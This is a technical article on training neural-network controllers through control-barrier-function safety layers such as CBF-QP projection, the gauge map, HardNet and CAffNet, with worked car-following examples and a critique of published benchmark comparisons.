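OptNet handled quadratic programs in one fixed matrix form. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to a much larger class of convex problems and released it as the library cvxpylayers. The user writes the problem in CVXPY, a modelling language close to mathematical notation, and marks some quantities as parameters. For a CBF-QP these could be û, L_g h and the sum L_f h + α(h). The library converts the problem into a standard form, solves it and converts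 the solution back. The user must follow rules that guarantee both conversions are affine, which makes them easy to differentiate. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) describes how the library differentiates the solving step using the KKT conditions.

Yang and colleagues built their projection layer with cvxpylayers in 2022, and in July 2026 Li and colleagues still called it the standard approach for training under safety constraints. According to its project page, *Solve and differentiate Convex Optimization problems on the GPU*, cvxpylayers now works with PyTorch, JAX and MLX and can use solvers that run on GPUs.

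Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train through a barrier-based projection with qpax, a quadratic program solver for JAX. A designer can also use a solver that doesn't provide derivatives. *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2024) takes the solution from any solver, identifies the active constraints, and solves a reduced linear system for the derivative. Newer solvers for robotics, such as *ODYN* (2026), include a differentiable layer.

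### How the cost of braking reaches earlier inputs

The car-following problem looks like a bad case for this kind of training. It has one input, so an active CBF condition leaves no direction in which the input can vary: I − aaᵀ/‖a‖² = 1 − 4.5²/4.5² = 0. While the filter is braking, changes to the network's proposed input don't affect the car as long as the proposal stays above the bound.

The applied input does depend on the state, though. With α(h) = h and h = d − 1.8v, the bound from the CBF condition becomes

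u = (16 + d − 2.62v)/4.5.

An extra metre per second of speed lowers the applied input by 0.58, and an extra metre of gap raises it by 0.22. The speed and the gap were determined by earlier inputs, which came from the network if the filter was inactive at the time. The gradient reaches the network through those earlier inputs, via the term ∂P/∂x.

Three time steps of half a second are enough to show this. The follower starts at 30 m/s with a gap of 66 metres, and the network outputs 0.5 before projection at every step. Yang and colleagues train with steps of 0.1 seconds, but the longer steps here make the effects large enough to see.

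| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Highest safe input | Proposed input | Applied input | Change in applied input per unit of first proposed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 66.0 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 29.1 | 59.0 | −0.29 | 0.5 | −0.29 | −0.73 |
| 1 | 27.3 | 52.4 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.30 |

At the start, the proposed input is within the bound, so the filter passes it. By 0.5 seconds, the gap has shrunk by 7 metres and the filter brakes. It brakes harder at 1 second.

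The last column comes from the chain rule. One more unit of input at the start would raise the speed half a second later by 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 m/s, and the filter would then lower the input by 1.25 × 0.58 = 0.73. That extra braking would remove most of the extra speed, so at 1 second the car would be only 0.28 m/s faster, but the gap would be 0.63 metres shorter. Together these would lower the applied input by 0.30.

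Yang and colleagues use the running cost 0.01(v − 30)² + 0.05u², which rewards driving close to 30 m/s and penalises effort. Summed over the three steps and multiplied by the step length, it has the following derivative with respect to the first proposed input:

- 0.025 from the effort of the first input itself
- −0.018 from the later speeds, which would be closer to 30 m/s
- 0.021 from the later braking, which would be harder.

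The total is positive (0.028), so a gradient step lowers the throttle at the start, before the filter has intervened. If the later proposals stay at 0.5, a first input of about 0.22 gives the lowest cost.

The second and third proposals contribute nothing to the gradient, because ∂P/∂û is zero at both steps. The network's weights still change through the derivative of its output at the first state, and this can also change its proposals at other states because they depend on the same weights.

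Without ∂P/∂x, the result would have the wrong sign. If the calculation treated the two braking inputs as constants, the braking term would disappear, and the extra speed at 1 second would appear to be 1.19 m/s instead of 0.28 m/s, because the calculation would omit the extra braking that the filter applies in response. The speed term would become −0.043 and the total −0.018, so training would raise the throttle, which increases the true cost.

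In the derivation printed in *Opt-ODENet*, Miao and colleagues write the derivative of the applied input with respect to the state as ∂P/∂û·∂π/∂x. This includes only the path through the network and omits a term, because the constraints of their quadratic program also depend on the state. For the car under braking, the product is zero. Automatic differentiation of the whole rollout includes the missing term if the program computes L_f h, L_g h and α(h) from the simulated state rather than treating them as constants.

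### What the method needs

The backward recursion uses the derivatives of f and g, so the designer needs an accurate, differentiable model of the system. Yang et al. and Miao et al. both assume known dynamics. Without such a model, the designer has to estimate the gradient by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning.

The designer also needs a valid CBF before training starts, because the layer has no output or derivative at a state where no input is safe. With α(h) = h/2, for example, a training rollout that starts with the car at 30 m/s and a gap of 60 metres would fail at its first step. Yang and colleagues assume that a valid CBF is given.

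The rollouts must also be long enough to include the corrections. In the three-step example, a one-step rollout would have included only the effort of the first input. Yang and colleagues train with a horizon of one second and test over 20 seconds. One test run starts at 30 m/s with a gap of 100 metres. From there, with α(h) = h, a car at full throttle takes about 2.7 seconds to reach the point where the filter intervenes, so a one-second training rollout from the same state would contain no correction. The network has to learn about the filter from rollouts that start closer to the lead car. Yang and colleagues say that a longer horizon always helps the trained controller but requires more computation during training. A terminal cost can partly replace a longer horizon if it is high for states that will soon need a large correction.

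### Kinks where constraints switch

The applied input changes continuously with the proposed one, but its derivative does not. For the car, the layer returns the smaller of û and the bound, so the slope is 1 below the bound, 0 above it, and undefined at the bound. Most neural networks already contain kinks like this, because the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), has one at z = 0.

Amos and Kolter prove that the solution of a quadratic program layer is differentiable for almost all values of its data if the objective is strictly convex and any equality constraints are independent. At the remaining points, the Clarke generalised Jacobian replaces the derivative. It is the set of all limits of nearby derivatives, together with the weighted averages of those limits. For the car at the bound, it contains every number from 0 to 1.

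The existence of such a set does not prove that training converges. Li and colleagues prove convergence for an approximate gradient that takes less computation, in the sense that training comes arbitrarily close to points where the generalised derivative contains zero. Their proof covers idealised training with infinitely small steps and assumes, among other things, that the rows of A are linearly independent at every state. A program that lists both the upper and lower limits of the same actuator breaks this assumption, because one row is the negative of the other. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) constructs a different generalised derivative for projections onto polytopes, which works with standard optimisers such as Adam.

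Kinks also cause numerical problems. Exactly where a constraint switches, λᵢ and Aᵢu − bᵢ are both zero, so one row of the linear system for du and dλ is all zeros and the system has no unique solution. Near a switch, the system is badly conditioned, so small rounding errors can produce large errors in the gradient. Li and colleagues report that training with cvxpylayers diverged on a task with five quadcopters but succeeded after they added relaxation variables to the quadratic program. They attribute such failures to badly conditioned KKT systems. *CuPIQP* (2026), a GPU solver, keeps small extra terms on the diagonal of the matrix, which make the system solvable everywhere but the gradient slightly inexact.

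### A filter that is active throughout

The gradient is exactly zero, whatever the cost function, if a single-input controller triggers the filter at every step of a rollout. No applied input then depends on any proposed input, directly or through an earlier state. This happens when the car starts at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 metres and the network always outputs full throttle. Even if braking harder at the start would lower the cost, this rollout would provide no gradient towards it. Reinforcement learning researchers call the underlying problem action aliasing.

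Sampling many initial states helps, since a start at 66 metres gives a useful gradient while a start at 60 metres gives none. Controllers with several inputs lose less of the gradient, because one active constraint blocks it in only one direction.

The barrier's own parameters can be learned only while the safety filter is active, unlike a network in front of the layer, which learns most directly while the filter is inactive. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) tunes two such parameters by differentiating a CBF-QP whose solution determines the force a drone's operator feels in the control stick. It leaves out recorded moments with no active constraint or no corrective force because they carry little information about the parameters.

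Another remedy changes only the derivative. *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method* (2024) first solves the quadratic program accurately. It then moves to a nearby point slightly inside the constraints, where λᵢ(bᵢ − Aᵢu) equals a small positive number κ instead of zero, and differentiates there. *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision* (2026) uses the same three stages. The machine still receives the exact solution, so safety is unaffected.

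For the car with a bound of −0.58 and a proposed input of 0.5, setting κ = 0.1 gives a slope of about 0.07 instead of 0. The network then gets a weak signal about whether more or less braking would help. The signal shrinks as the proposal moves further above the bound. A larger κ strengthens it but also moves the gradient further from the true derivative of the cost.

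## Safety layers that do without a quadratic program

The interior-point remedy keeps the quadratic program and smooths only its derivative. Other layers replace the program because it requires a numerical solver to run at every time step, or because the closest-point projection discards part of the gradient whenever it corrects the network. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) gives practical examples of the solver problem. A flight controller that contains a solver needs certification in all possible flight scenarios. In reinforcement learning, thousands of simulations may run in parallel on a GPU, and solving a program at every step of each one takes too much computation. Most of the replacements fix either the solver problem or the gradient problem, but not both.

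### Stretching a box onto the safe inputs

Keeping a network's output inside an arbitrary polytope is hard, but a hyperbolic tangent as the last activation keeps it inside a box by limiting every output to the range from −1 to 1. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, therefore let the network choose a point v in this box and map the box onto the set of safe inputs. The point v gives a direction from some central safe input and the fraction of the way to go towards the edge of the set, rather than a proposed throttle or velocity.

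Suppose for the moment that the safe inputs form a bounded polytope Q with zero in its interior, described by inequalities Fᵢᵀw ≤ gᵢ with every gᵢ positive. The gauge of a point v is

γ_Q(v) = maxᵢ Fᵢᵀv / gᵢ.

A point on the edge of Q has gauge 1, and a point halfway there has gauge ½. The gauge map is

G(v) = (‖v‖∞ / γ_Q(v))·v,

where ‖v‖∞ is the largest entry of v in absolute value, and G(0) = 0. It keeps the direction of v and changes its length so that the gauge of the result equals ‖v‖∞. A point 80% of the way to the edge of the box lands 80% of the way to the edge of Q.

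The map is one-to-one because two outputs with the same result must lie on the same ray from zero, and on each ray the fraction determines the point. It also reaches every point of Q. Tabas and Zhang conclude that a large enough network feeding into the map can approximate any safe controller. The map avoids action aliasing because different outputs always give different applied inputs.

Zero is usually not in the interior of the safe inputs, so the layer needs another centre. Tabas and Zhang regulate the frequency of an electricity grid, which they model as a linear system with bounded disturbances. They compute a polytope of safe states together with a linear controller Kx that keeps the grid inside it. At every state in the polytope's interior, Kx lies in the interior of the safe inputs, so it can serve as the centre, which gives the whole layer a closed form. In simulations of a three-generator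 grid, the trained controller had a lower cost than Kx and the same safety guarantee.

Nonlinear systems rarely come with such a controller. Yang and colleagues adapted the gauge map to CBFs by using the Chebyshev centre, which is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the safe inputs. A linear program finds it:

maximise R over u and R ≥ 0, subject to

−L_g h·u + R‖L_g h‖ ≤ L_f h + α(h),

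aᵢᵀu + R‖aᵢ‖ ≤ bᵢ for every actuator limit aᵢᵀu ≤ bᵢ.

The terms with R keep the centre at least a distance R from every constraint. Write u_c for the solution and K for the safe inputs. The applied input is

u = u_c + G(v), with Q = K − u_c.

The network's output satisfies ‖v‖∞ ≤ 1, so G(v) has a gauge of at most 1 and lies in the shifted set Q. Adding u_c gives the applied input, which lies in K. The applied input therefore satisfies the CBF condition and the actuator limits at every state, whatever the network's weights.

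### The gauge map on the car and the robot

For the car at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 metres and α(h) = h, the safe inputs run from −1 to −0.578. The linear program returns the midpoint, −0.789, and the half-width, 0.211. With one input, the gauge map only multiplies by the half-width, so

u = −0.789 + 0.211·v.

The safety layer changes a network output of 0.5 to −0.683, so the car brakes harder than under the CBF-QP, which would return −0.578. The derivative of the applied input with respect to the network output is 0.211, whereas it is zero for the CBF-QP's projection. The network can therefore learn directly whether more or less braking would have lowered the cost.

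For an example with two inputs, suppose the robot touches the round obstacle at (3, 0) and can move at up to 3 m/s along each axis. The barrier condition is u₁ ≥ 0, so the safe inputs form a rectangle with u₁ between 0 and 3, u₂ between −3 and 3, and centre (1.5, 0). If the network outputs v = (−0.8, 0.4), the gauge is 0.8/1.5 = 0.53 and the stretch factor is 0.8/0.53 = 1.5. The applied input is (1.5, 0) + 1.5·(−0.8, 0.4) = (0.3, 0.6). Near this v, the derivative is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the gradient passes through in both directions, while the projection removes the gradient along the direction into the obstacle.

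This holds in general because the stretch factor depends only on the direction of v. The determinant of the derivative is therefore that factor raised to the power of the number of inputs, and it is never zero. The map has kinks, for instance where the ray through v passes through a corner of the polytope. Tabas and Zhang call their policy differentiable, but their proof provides subgradients, which are enough for training.

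In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) list a full-rank derivative among the properties they want from a safety layer, because a rank-deficient one loses information. They study projection onto the boundary and the ray mask, a radial map related to the gauge map. They also want the layer to intervene as little as possible, but the gauge map changes even safe outputs. At 30 m/s and a gap of 66 metres, the car's safe inputs run from −1 to 0.76, so an output of 0.5 is already safe, yet the gauge map turns it into 0.32. This does no harm if the network was trained with the map, since it can learn to output a larger number, but it makes the gauge map a poor choice for correcting a finished controller.

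### What the gauge map loses

The gauge map requires the set of safe inputs to have an interior, that is, R > 0, but a valid CBF guarantees only that at least one safe input exists. When the car drives at 25 m/s with a gap of 45 metres, h = 0 and the bound from the CBF condition is exactly −1, so full braking is the only safe input. The CBF-QP returns this input, but the gauge map divides by zero. For the same reason, the gauge map cannot handle equality constraints.

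The gradient shrinks before the range of safe inputs vanishes. If the gap is 45 centimetres larger at the same speed, the safe inputs run from −1 to −0.9, and the derivative is 0.05. The training signal is weakest in the states where the car has the least room, although the network's choice also matters least there.

The last activation can also remove most of the gradient. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent is 1 − v², where v is its output, so an output of 0.99 passes back only 2% of the gradient. A network that has learned to output nearly the maximum control in every state would still learn slowly. Tabas and Zhang point out that the designer can tune the steepness of the activation to push outputs towards the edge of the set of safe actions or away from it. A projection, by contrast, tends to put many outputs on the edge.

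The set of safe inputs must be bounded, which rules out the planar robot without speed limits. The usual CBF theorem also requires the applied input to vary continuously with the state, but Yang and colleagues prove only that the input is safe at each state. In the robot's rectangle, the largest circle that fits has radius 1.5, and its centre can lie anywhere from u₂ = −1.5 to u₂ = 1.5. The Chebyshev centre is therefore not unique, and the solver's choice could jump between neighbouring states. This problem does not arise with a single input, because the centre is then unique.

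### HardNet

If the solver is the main concern, a closed-form correction is more attractive. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, start from constraints with a lower and an upper bound,

b^l ≤ Au ≤ b^u,

where A and both bounds may depend on the state. Their correction is

u = û + A⁺[ReLU(b^l − Aû) − ReLU(Aû − b^u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

This works because AA⁺ is the identity, so multiplying both sides by A shows that Au equals Aû with every out-of-bounds entry moved to the nearest bound. Violated constraints end up on their boundary, and the values of satisfied ones do not change. With a single constraint, the formula is the closed-form solution of the CBF-QP.

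With more constraints, HardNet generally doesn't return the closest safe input, because its correction has to move parallel to the boundary of each satisfied constraint. For example, if the constraints are u₁ ≤ 0 and u₁ + c·u₂ ≤ 1 and the proposed input is (1, 0), the closest safe input is (0, 0). HardNet instead keeps the second constraint's value at 1 and returns (0, 1/c). This is (0, 1) for c = 1, but (0, 10) for c = 0.1, where the two constraints are nearly parallel.

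The inverse of AAᵀ exists only if the rows of A are linearly independent, so HardNet can enforce no more two-sided constraints than there are inputs. This is a severe restriction for CBFs, because upper and lower limits on every actuator already use all the rows and leave none for the barrier. A controller with one input avoids the problem because all its constraints bound the same scalar. The designer can merge them into one interval, and HardNet then clips the proposed input to that interval, as the CBF-QP does.

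In their control experiment, Min and Azizan steer a unicycle past two elliptical obstacles, each with its own CBF. The unicycle has two inputs, so the layer can enforce at most two barrier conditions. The trained controller had an average cost of 519 and violated no constraints, while a CBF-QP around a hand-designed controller that ignored the obstacles had an average cost of 948. Evaluation took 2.7 ms for the trained controller and 579 ms for the CBF-QP. The controller inside the CBF-QP was not trained, so the difference in cost reflects the benefit of training as well as that of the layer.

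With HardNet, the gradient still vanishes in some directions. HardNet sets one entry of Au to its bound for each violated constraint, so changing the proposed input in the corresponding direction does not change the output. For the car, the derivative is zero whenever the layer brakes, as with the projection.

### What universal approximation means here

Min and Azizan prove that HardNet can enforce constraints without ruling out good controllers. By contrast, a layer that always applied full braking would keep many cars safe but rule out every useful controller. Their result assumes that the states of interest form a closed and bounded set, that A varies continuously with the state, and that the constraints can be met and have independent rows. Under these assumptions, if plain networks can approximate every function in some class, networks with the HardNet layer can approximate every function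 in that class that satisfies the constraints. The proof bounds the error after the correction by a multiple of the error before it, so a network close enough to the target stays close.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Min and Azizan prove a similar result for the exact closest-point projection onto any convex set, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer HardNet to a projection.

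### Formulas for every set of active constraints

The exact CBF-QP also has closed forms, one for each set of constraints that may be active. Mestres and colleagues collect them for any number of barriers. If Ā and b̄ hold the active rows of Au ≤ b, the solution is

u = û − Āᵀ(ĀĀᵀ)⁻¹(Āû − b̄).

The formula for a given active set is correct if the multipliers (ĀĀᵀ)⁻¹(Āû − b̄) are all nonnegative and the remaining constraints hold strictly. The active rows must be linearly independent at every state. Trying every active set soon becomes impractical, because the number of sets grows combinatorially with the number of constraints. Mestres and colleagues avoid this search with a controller that keeps using one formula while both conditions hold and calls a solver only when the active set changes.

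Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, do try the combinations, and add a learned component. The controller has two network outputs, the proposed input û and a second vector w. For each subset S of the constraints, with rows A_S and bounds b_S, the layer computes the candidate

u_S = û − A_S⁺(A_S û − b_S) + (I − A_S⁺A_S)w.

The first part moves the proposed input perpendicularly onto the surface where the constraints in S hold with equality. The last term moves it along that surface by an amount the network sets. The layer discards every candidate that violates a constraint outside S and applies the remaining one closest to û. If û is already safe, the layer returns it unchanged.

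If any safe input exists, at least one candidate satisfies every constraint. When the safe inputs form a bounded polytope, the constraints in some subset meet at a corner. The surface for that subset is a single point, so the candidate is the corner, whatever û and w are. *CAffNet* covers unbounded sets with a similar argument about their smallest faces. The rows need not be independent, and there may be more rows than inputs, so one layer can include actuator limits and several barriers. The universal approximation result also carries over.

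With the robot again at (3, 0), û = (−3, 0) and w = (0, 1), the subset that contains only the barrier condition gives (0, 0) + (0, 1), so the robot slides sideways at 1 m/s. A plain projection would leave it standing still. The network could have produced the same sideways motion under a projection by proposing (−3, 1), so here w gives it a second way to learn a motion that was already available. With w = 0 and ordinary distance, the layer solves the CBF-QP exactly by enumeration, because the true active set is among the subsets it tries.

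The learned term can make the applied input discontinuous. If the proposed input is (0, 0), it is safe and the robot stands still, but if it is (−0.01, 0), the layer corrects it to (0, 1). The applied input jumps by the full sideways component of w as soon as the proposed input violates a constraint. It can also jump when two candidates are equally close. The usual CBF theorem assumes a Lipschitz continuous controller, so it no longer applies. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao and colleagues instead use Filippov's notion of a solution, in which the system at a jump may move with any weighted average of the neighbouring velocities. Each neighbouring input satisfies the CBF condition, which is linear in the input, so every weighted average satisfies it too. The safe set therefore stays forward invariant, though a real actuator might still chatter.

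### How the enumeration grows

For n constraints and m inputs, CAffNet tries every nonempty subset of up to min(n, m) constraints, at most 2ⁿ − 1 in total. The robot, with two inputs, four speed limits and one obstacle, has 5 constraints and 15 subsets to try. A machine with ten inputs, an upper and a lower limit on each, and ten barriers has 30 constraints and about 53 million subsets.

A lighter version, CAffNet-Lite, keeps only the subsets with a single constraint and those of the largest size. For a fixed number of inputs, its computation grows polynomially with the number of constraints. With two inputs it saves nothing, since there are no sizes in between. For the ten-input machine it still leaves 30 million candidates.

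Zhao and colleagues timed the layers on an optimisation task with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. Written as inequalities, these become 11 constraints with 1,023 subsets. For 1,000 test problems, HardNet took 1.8 ms, CAffNet 1,298 ms, CAffNet's lighter version 714 ms and the general-purpose optimiser IPOPT about 26 seconds. CAffNet violated no constraint. HardNet slightly violated nearly all the equalities, as expected, because the task has more constraints than outputs and so breaks HardNet's rank condition. On a unicycle task with three obstacles, CAffNet again satisfied every constraint, at about twice the cost of HardNet, which drove into obstacles.

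As with HardNet, the gradient has no component in the directions that the chosen constraints fix, so for the car it is zero while the layer brakes. The vector w does not help there, because the constraint boundary is a single point and leaves no direction to move along.

### A fixed number of polynomial steps

All the layers so far handle flat-sided sets of safe inputs. A discrete-time barrier condition with a quadratic barrier gives a curved set instead, an ellipsoid, if the next state depends linearly on the input apart from a constant. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, describe the ellipsoid by

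q(u) = (u − c)ᵀM(u − c) ≤ 1

and approximate the projection onto it with a chain of blocks. The chain starts at the centre c, and each block takes one step

u⁺ = u − s·[u − û + 2μ·q(u)^(k−1)·M(u − c)].

The term u − û pulls towards the proposed input. The remaining term pushes back towards the centre, and a larger exponent k concentrates that push near the edge. The weight μ must be at least max(0, √q(û) − 1)/(2λ₋) and the step size s at most 1/(1 + (4k − 2)μλ₊), where λ₋ and λ₊ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. Every block then returns a safe input, so the designer can stop after any number of blocks, whereas an ordinary solver stopped early may return an unsafe input.

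Stopping early makes the projection less accurate. The paper bounds the squared distance to the exact projection, and when κ = 2μλ₊ > 1, this bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/κ), where N is the number of blocks. With κ = 5, halving the bound takes roughly 32 times as many blocks. Proposals far outside the ellipsoid require a large μ and therefore have the weakest accuracy guarantee.

Findeisen and colleagues trained a drone controller with ten blocks to imitate a model predictive controller in simulated mazes. Before training, every flight without the safety layer hit a wall. Adding the layer prevented all of these collisions, but none of the flights with it reached the goal. The guarantee covers only undisturbed motion, and gusts pushed some flights out of their assigned region. The gradient through the blocks can also vanish, so the training loss includes a small term that compares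 the network's proposal with the expert's action, which requires having an expert to imitate.

### Smooth formulas for safe control

Projections have kinks where constraints switch, and some control designs need smooth controllers. Mestres and colleagues, in their work on universal formulas, construct one for any number of constraints Aᵢ + Bᵢᵀu < 0. At each state the controller applies the input that minimises

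J(u) = −Σᵢ (‖Bᵢ‖² + ‖u‖²) / (2(Aᵢ + Bᵢᵀu)).

Each denominator approaches zero at the boundary of its constraint, so J grows without limit there and the minimum lies strictly inside. The function is strictly convex, which makes the minimiser unique, and the minimiser depends smoothly on the coefficients. With one input and one constraint, it reduces to a formula that Eduardo Sontag published in 1989 for stabilising nonlinear systems:

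u = −(A + √(A² + B⁴))/B, or 0 if B = 0.

For the car travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 metres, the CBF condition is 2.6 + 4.5u < 0. Adding the actuator limits and minimising J gives an input of about −0.83. The calculation doesn't use a proposed input, so the formula is a complete controller and not a correction of a learned one. A designer can adjust it only by weighting the constraints differently in the sum. Like the gauge map, it requires a safe region with an interior.

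With several constraints, the minimiser has no closed form, and searching for it numerically at every state is often slower than solving a quadratic program. Mestres and colleagues train a network to predict the minimiser from the coefficients Aᵢ and Bᵢ. Because the state is not fed to the network, one trained network works for every system with the same number of inputs and constraints, or fewer. They rescale the coefficients to keep the training data in a bounded set.

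On two tasks with two inputs and two constraints, the network took 0.05 ms per evaluation, while a quadratic program for safety and stability took 1.7 ms. The numerical search averaged between 1.3 and 6.9 ms, depending on the task and the starting point. With ten inputs and ten constraints, the network took 0.7 ms and the quadratic program 2.4 ms, so the network went from about 34 times as fast to about 3.4 times as fast. Solving the quadratic program through CVXPY added the time needed to convert the problem.

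The approximation has no hard safety guarantee, although the simulated trajectories stayed safe. Adding a HardNet layer on top restores the guarantee, but it adds 0.15 ms per evaluation and reintroduces kinks in the controller. Mestres and colleagues leave open whether an architecture can be smooth, satisfy hard constraints and approximate every safe controller.

### The layers compared

All the layers in the table need at least one safe input at every state. The gradient column describes how the network's output affects the applied input while the layer is correcting that output.

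| Layer | Online computation | Gradient | Further requirements | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-QP | Quadratic program | Loses one direction per independent active constraint | None | No direct signal to a single-input network |
| Gauge map with Chebyshev centre | Linear program and a short formula | Keeps every direction, scaled by the size of the safe region | Bounded safe inputs with an interior | Safe region shrinks to a point |
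| HardNet | One matrix formula | Loses one direction per violated constraint | Independent rows, at most one per input | Actuator limits leave no row for the barrier |
| CAffNet | One formula per subset of constraints | Loses the directions fixed by the chosen subset | None | Too many subsets; jumps in the applied input |
| Polynomial blocks | Fixed number of additions and multiplications | Can vanish | Ellipsoid of safe inputs with a known centre | Inaccurate projection of distant proposals |
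| Universal formula | Convex minimisation | None, as there is no proposed input | Safe inputs with an interior | Cannot follow a learned preference |
| Network trained on the universal formula | One network evaluation | None, for the same reason | Training data for the given numbers of inputs and constraints | May violate a constraint |

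## Built-in layer against added filter on the same tasks

Training a network through a safety layer takes far more computation than training a network without one, so it is worthwhile only if the resulting controller performs better than an ordinary network with a filter added after training. Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running both designs on two simulated tasks.

### The controllers and the tests

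Two of Yang and colleagues' six controllers have a built-in safety layer. One ends in the CBF-QP (the projection layer) and the other in the gauge map around the Chebyshev centre (the gauge layer). Both were trained only on the running cost of the task. Yang and colleagues also trained a network of the same architecture without a safety layer, adding penalties for safety violations to its training cost. They tested this network both alone and with a CBF-QP added.

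The other two controllers need no training. The first applies the Chebyshev centre at every state, which the gauge layer also returns when its network outputs zero. The second, MPC, plans ahead at each step and is a benchmark for good safe behaviour.

The networks were trained on rollouts that started from random states and used time steps of 0.1 seconds. These rollouts lasted 1 second for car following and 2 seconds for the aircraft task. Each test lasted 20 seconds, and the published figures are averages over five randomly drawn initial states.

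### Car following

The car, the barrier and the running cost, 0.01(v − 30)² + 0.05u², are those of the earlier worked examples.

| Controller | Safe | Cost | Constant speed with the same cost (m/s) | Training time per epoch (s) | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare network | No | 640.3 | 12.1 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Added filter | Yes | 818.2 | 9.8 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Projection layer | Yes | 258.3 | 18.8 | 11.0 | 0.35 |
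| Gauge layer | Yes | 270.9 | 18.5 | 8.3 | 0.28 |
| Chebyshev centre | Yes | 734.8 | 10.9 | none | 0.26 |
| MPC | Yes | 269.3 | 18.5 | none | 3.11 |

The speeds are converted from the costs to make the costs easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues define the cost as an integral over time, but by that definition a car that stood still for 20 seconds would reach only 180, so the printed costs must be sums over the 200 time steps without the step length of 0.1 as a factor. On this scale, driving at the lead car's 16 m/s throughout gives a cost of about 396. A good controller can achieve a lower cost, because a car that starts with spare distance can drive faster than the lead car until it has used up that distance.

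Both built-in layers have a control cost about two thirds lower than the added filter's. They match MPC's control cost in roughly a tenth of its solve time. The projection layer's control cost is slightly lower than MPC's, which is possible because MPC optimises over a limited time window at each step and not over the whole run.

The added filter accounts for only 178 of the 560 points between it and the projection layer. The bare network's cost is already 640, which is 382 points higher than the projection layer's, even though the bare network is free to break the safety constraint.

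With safety ignored, a car that starts at 30 m/s can hold full throttle for 20 seconds at a total cost of about 29. The bare network's cost is over twenty times as high, so it must drive far too slowly. The penalties for unsafe states are a more likely cause than the short training horizon, and they may have made the network drive slowly without making it safe. The short horizon doesn't explain the slow driving because full throttle lowers the total cost even over a one-second rollout. At 16 m/s, one second of full throttle lowers the speed term by about 0.3 and adds 0.05 for effort.

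A network that always outputs full throttle would have done better than the trained network with the same kind of filter. When an added CBF-QP with α(h) = h corrects its output, this controller brakes once the filter intervenes and settles behind the lead car. Its total cost is about 270 in the test run that starts at 30 m/s with a gap of 100 metres. That figure comes from a single start, but the projection layer and MPC average about the same over all five starts, while the trained network with its filter averages 818.

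When the car has plenty of room, the safe inputs run from −1 to 1, so the Chebyshev centre is zero and the car coasts, slowly losing speed. Even coasting for the whole run from the same start gives a total cost of about 685, which is lower than the added filter's. The car-following result therefore shows mainly that Yang and colleagues put their filter behind a poor network, and it gives little idea of how much a built-in layer would gain over a filter behind a good network.

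### Two aircraft on a collision course

In the aircraft task, one controller flies two aircraft in two dimensions. It sets four control inputs, a speed between 0.1 and 1 and a turning rate between −1 and 1 for each aircraft. One aircraft should fly left and stay near a horizontal position of −5, and the other should fly right and stay near 5. They must stay at least 0.5 apart. The barrier function comes from earlier work on fixed-wing aircraft and accounts for the input limits.

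In the run that Yang and colleagues plot, the aircraft start 1 apart, facing each other, and each has to get past the other to reach its target. At full speed they would reach the minimum separation after a quarter of a second. The 2-second training rollouts are long enough to include such an encounter but too short for the aircraft to reach their targets, which are 5.5 away.

| Controller | Safe | Cost | Training time per epoch (s) | Solve time (s) |
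|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare network | No | 712.0 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Added filter | Yes | 2,557.6 | 0.24 | 1.28 |
| Projection layer | Yes | 1,900.7 | 133.0 | 1.30 |
| Gauge layer | Yes | 2,157.8 | 101.5 | 0.74 |
| Chebyshev centre | Yes | 3,495.9 | none | 0.69 |
| MPC | Yes | 1,346.8 | none | 44.1 |

This task is the more informative of the two because the bare network has the lowest cost and fails only on safety. Adding the filter multiplies its cost by 3.6. Some increase is unavoidable, since the bare network saves time or distance by flying the aircraft too close together. But MPC keeps the aircraft safely apart at a cost of 1,347, so at least 1,211 of the 1,846 points that the filter adds are avoidable.

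The projection layer recovers 657 of those 1,211 points, or 54%, and the gauge layer recovers 400, or 33%. Both layers lower the cost, but by much less than the car-following figures suggest. The best built-in layer's cost is still 41% higher than MPC's.

MPC takes 34 times as long to solve as the projection layer. If the solve time covers a whole test run of 200 steps, MPC takes about 220 milliseconds per step and the projection layer takes 6.5 milliseconds. The steps are 100 milliseconds apart, so this MPC implementation would be too slow to control the aircraft in real time. The added filter takes about as long as the projection layer because both solve the same quadratic program at run time.

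### What a fairer comparison would hold equal

Each average covers only five initial states and is reported without a measure of spread, so small differences mean little. In car following, the projection layer, the gauge layer and MPC are within 13 points of one another, and another five states might reverse their order. Even the aircraft result could depend on a single encounter. If the two designs had equal costs from four of the starts, the added filter's cost from the fifth would have to be 3,285 higher to produce the 657-point difference in the averages. A head-on start might produce an excess that large.

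The network behind the added filter was also trained with penalties, while the others were not, so the comparison varies the training objective as well as the safety layer. A heavy penalty keeps the network away from states that the filter would have handled well, and a light one leaves the filter with many corrections to make. The added filter should be compared at its best penalty weight, chosen from a range that includes zero.

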